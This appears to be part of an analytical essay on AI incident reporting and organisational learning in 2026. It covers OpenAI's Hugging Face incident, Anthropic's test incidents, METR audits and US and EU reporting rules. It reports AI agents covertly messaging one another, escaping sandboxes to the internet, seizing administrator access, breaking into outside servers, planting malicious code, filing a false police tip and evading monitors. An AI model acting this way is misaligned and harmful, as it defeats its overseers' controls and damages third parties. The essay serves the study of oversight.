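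AI developers have moved fastest on outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have. Auditors still cannot publish everything they see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This kind of rivalry was rarely a problem for American nuclear companies when they inspected one another.

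Researchers proposed incident reporting for AI well before 2026. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) drew on the reporting systems of other industries, and Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* cited aviation and medicine as models for Britain. The large developers then agreed through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how much they were using the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a paper on getting timely warnings to the people who could act on them. That month, a team at OpenAI saw the first signs of what became the year's best-known AI incident.

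In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models because of an alleged way to bypass their safeguards, and the company withdrew them from everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). This was the clearest case of a halted release that year, and none of the four practices caused it.

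### From May to July at OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the break-in at Hugging Face comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

In May, AI agents in training began leaving messages for one another and found ways onto the internet. OpenAI had meant to prevent both in many of its training runs. An internal team saw examples of both in late May, but the leaders who later had to respond did not know how much the messages mattered.

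On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who responded traced it to a test of how well models could break into computer systems, and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents carried on, and on 4 July they overloaded the service and it failed.

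The next day, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the access the agents had gained and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to their test. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

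Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July, when agents were also inside one of its own research systems. It connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

These weeks closely resemble what Barry Turner called an incubation period. One team knew about the messages in May, and another found them again in June. But the leaders who handled the July outage treated it as a security fault in one service. They fixed the fault and restarted the tests without asking why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating.

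OpenAI was already using software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for. Leaving these tests unmonitored resembles what happened at BP, where lessons from one refinery did not reach another.

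The tests gave the agents a reason to misbehave. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI says it now trains models to report that a task is broken or to stop safely.

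The most promising change shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop an activity to those who want to continue it. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, much as NASA's managers had wanted proof of the damage to Columbia. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI made these changes after its own scare, though it could have made them after reading the Columbia report.

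The danger is easier to see in hindsight, and the on-call staff may have dealt with many strange alerts that came to nothing. But pausing a test for a few days would have caused little disruption, and by the restart on 7 July the company had seen an agent take over an internal service.

### The delayed notice to Australia

While reviewing its models' behaviour in August, OpenAI found that an agent had also entered an Australian government website in June. The agent was looking for statistics to answer questions in an internal test. When it kept meeting restrictions, it found a way round them and reached non-public files on the site, which publishes Medicare statistics. Australian officials believed it had seen no personal information, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

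OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company had waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman that the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI replied that it had been checking the facts, but later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

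The delay is a poor sign because OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face during that month. OpenAI was saying publicly that it had to escalate warnings faster while a government still did not know about an intrusion into its website. It is sensible to check facts before making an accusation, but an owner who knows about a possible break-in can start protecting the system before the investigation is finished. Hugging Face had heard from OpenAI within about a day of the company noticing suspicious activity, so OpenAI could move quickly.

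### Did other companies learn from it?

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing the records of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company had checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the access.

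Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected. One model recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. Another put a malicious program into a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library removed it about an hour later. The third stopped its attack after deciding that the target was real.

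The review is strong evidence of vicarious learning. Anthropic said it began the review because of OpenAI's incident, acted within days and found problems that nobody else had noticed. But Anthropic was learning from a company in its own field that runs similar tests.

Anthropic also listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It had found the incidents through its own review, and its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out. It thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and its newest model had stopped by itself. Each point had some basis, but the list resembles the habit Cook and Woods call "distancing through differencing."

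Two of those differences soon looked weaker. In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. It had since searched about 481 million records, using software to pick out 9.2 million for closer review, and had found no others as serious. It now thought that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers re-ran the newest model from earlier points in the incident, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped only by luck.

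Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting itself within six weeks, but the correction also shows why a company's first account of an incident may be too reassuring. In a letter that Rep. Casar's office released, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network activity before 23 July. They complained that Anthropic's earlier reply had not answered the question.

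The first lesson Anthropic drew was also fairly narrow, the kind of correction Turner had warned about. It looked for trouble in cybersecurity tests, but some of its later incidents came from ordinary tasks. In one, a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form went to the State Department's real website when the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, so at least some of them came after the July review.

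Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, and they found that the website had marked the tip as spam (ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The company has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

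The evidence about other organisations is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details from OpenAI, which suggests that they saw the incident as relevant to them. But Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta say that Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked. In August a government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute, disclosed that agents using an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent had invented online profiles to put pressure on the maintainer of a software project.

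Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to accept what the Hugging Face attack implied, and some commentators, including Tyler Cowen, did play it down. Among the large developers, Anthropic's list of differences is the clearest example of distancing, but Anthropic also did the most to check its own tests. An organisation can evidently distance itself from an incident and still learn from it, even in the same document.

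### Rules that wait for injuries

Most of these disclosures were voluntary. No American federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has escaped control. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI.

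SB 53's definitions probably explain why. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours from the start of 2027, but with essentially the same definition. Even the American law that delays safety rules for space passengers lets the regulator respond to some close calls.

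The European Union imposes a somewhat broader duty. Developers of the most powerful general models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, but the AI Office judged its account insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The law refers to death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance is not binding.

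After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. This was a government demand, not a statute with defined incidents and penalties.

In mid-October, three federal agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published detailed guidance that is voluntary but much better suited to learning before a disaster. They define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that undermine its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define near misses and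 give companies a way to report them. After an incident, they advise developers to preserve evidence, find the causes and strengthen their controls before restarting.

By that definition OpenAI probably had a control incident in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The guidance would also have called for a fuller investigation before the restart on 7 July. OpenAI might have ignored voluntary guidance, but the on-call staff would at least have had a written description of what they were seeing.

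GovAI's paper made seven recommendations to governments in September. They should require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and use inside a company. They should also require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible, and the preservation of specified records. They should try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and make developers plan repairs, check that the repairs happen and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

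Near-miss reports and coverage of internal testing would have helped most in 2026, because the known warnings at OpenAI came before anyone outside had suffered much harm. Identifying agents would have helped too, since Hugging Face announced its intrusion four days before OpenAI made the connection. Legal protection is harder to design. A frank report can help other companies prevent an accident, but Hoefer notes that it can also help a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer show what the company knew. The AI industry could adopt the limit in American aviation's confidential reporting system, which excludes accidents and crimes.

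### METR's review of the risk report

In October METR published the first of its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

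The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic went well beyond public relations by publishing such a critical assessment of its own safety argument.

A safety argument that depends on a model's weakness no longer holds when the model gets stronger. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research had been low, but thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, so METR could not stop anything even if it found that a model had crossed it.

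### How well are developers placed to learn?

According to Dahlin and colleagues, learning requires opportunity, motivation and ability. Developers now have plenty of opportunity, because OpenAI published a detailed timeline, Anthropic released the record of its most worrying incident, and accident reports from other industries have been public for decades. Redactions and late notices limit what competitors and governments can learn, but lack of information is not the main obstacle.

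AI developers have clearly become more motivated to work on safety since July. OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. It says this came at significant cost. A company that only wanted good publicity could have done much less. Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to its records and staff for an investigation. Both companies have also disclosed incidents that no law clearly required them to report.

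But competition still discourages caution. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, even as its chief executive called for a slowdown (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)). Anthropic says developers should slow down together, in a way that others can verify. That is a reasonable argument against slowing down alone, but it makes the company's caution depend partly on its rivals.

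Ability looks like the weakest of the three. Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not warn it of misalignment as serious as it later found. One type of monitor would have missed the worst of its incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Newer models did better in a simulation of that incident, but still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the model involved. Nuclear inspectors knew what a sound valve looked like, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing AI audits before the science can support them, because companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor can check and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control.

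On this evidence, AI developers are learning fairly quickly from their own field's small failures but much less from other fields' disasters. Before July, they had borrowed safety levels, safety cases and audits, which is more than many fields have done before a major accident. But these were mostly general practices, and there is little sign that any of them changed OpenAI's decisions on 27 June or 7 July. The stricter rules on stopping a run came after the break-in.

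Evidence from 2027 could improve that verdict. The strongest would be a developer delaying a valuable release because an outside reviewer rejected its safety argument. Records of staff stopping several runs under the 30-minute rule, before an agent reached anyone else's systems, would show that OpenAI had changed its practice as well as its written rules. An early reform by a developer would also improve the verdict if a document from the time traced it to a particular accident in aviation, chemicals or nuclear power.

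Faster notice would be easier to measure. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days, and Australia waited ten to fifteen weeks, depending on when in June the intrusion happened. If developers usually told the affected organisations within a few days, and outside investigators confirmed that they were reporting every incident, openness would depend less on each company's choice.

The verdict would be worse if agents broke out again through a failure that a company had already promised to fix, or if investigators found that staff saw warning signs and continued because of a release date. A year with no reported incidents would be hard to interpret, since companies might have prevented incidents, missed them or not disclosed them. To find out which, auditors would need to search a random sample of test records themselves, including records from tests that the company considered harmless.
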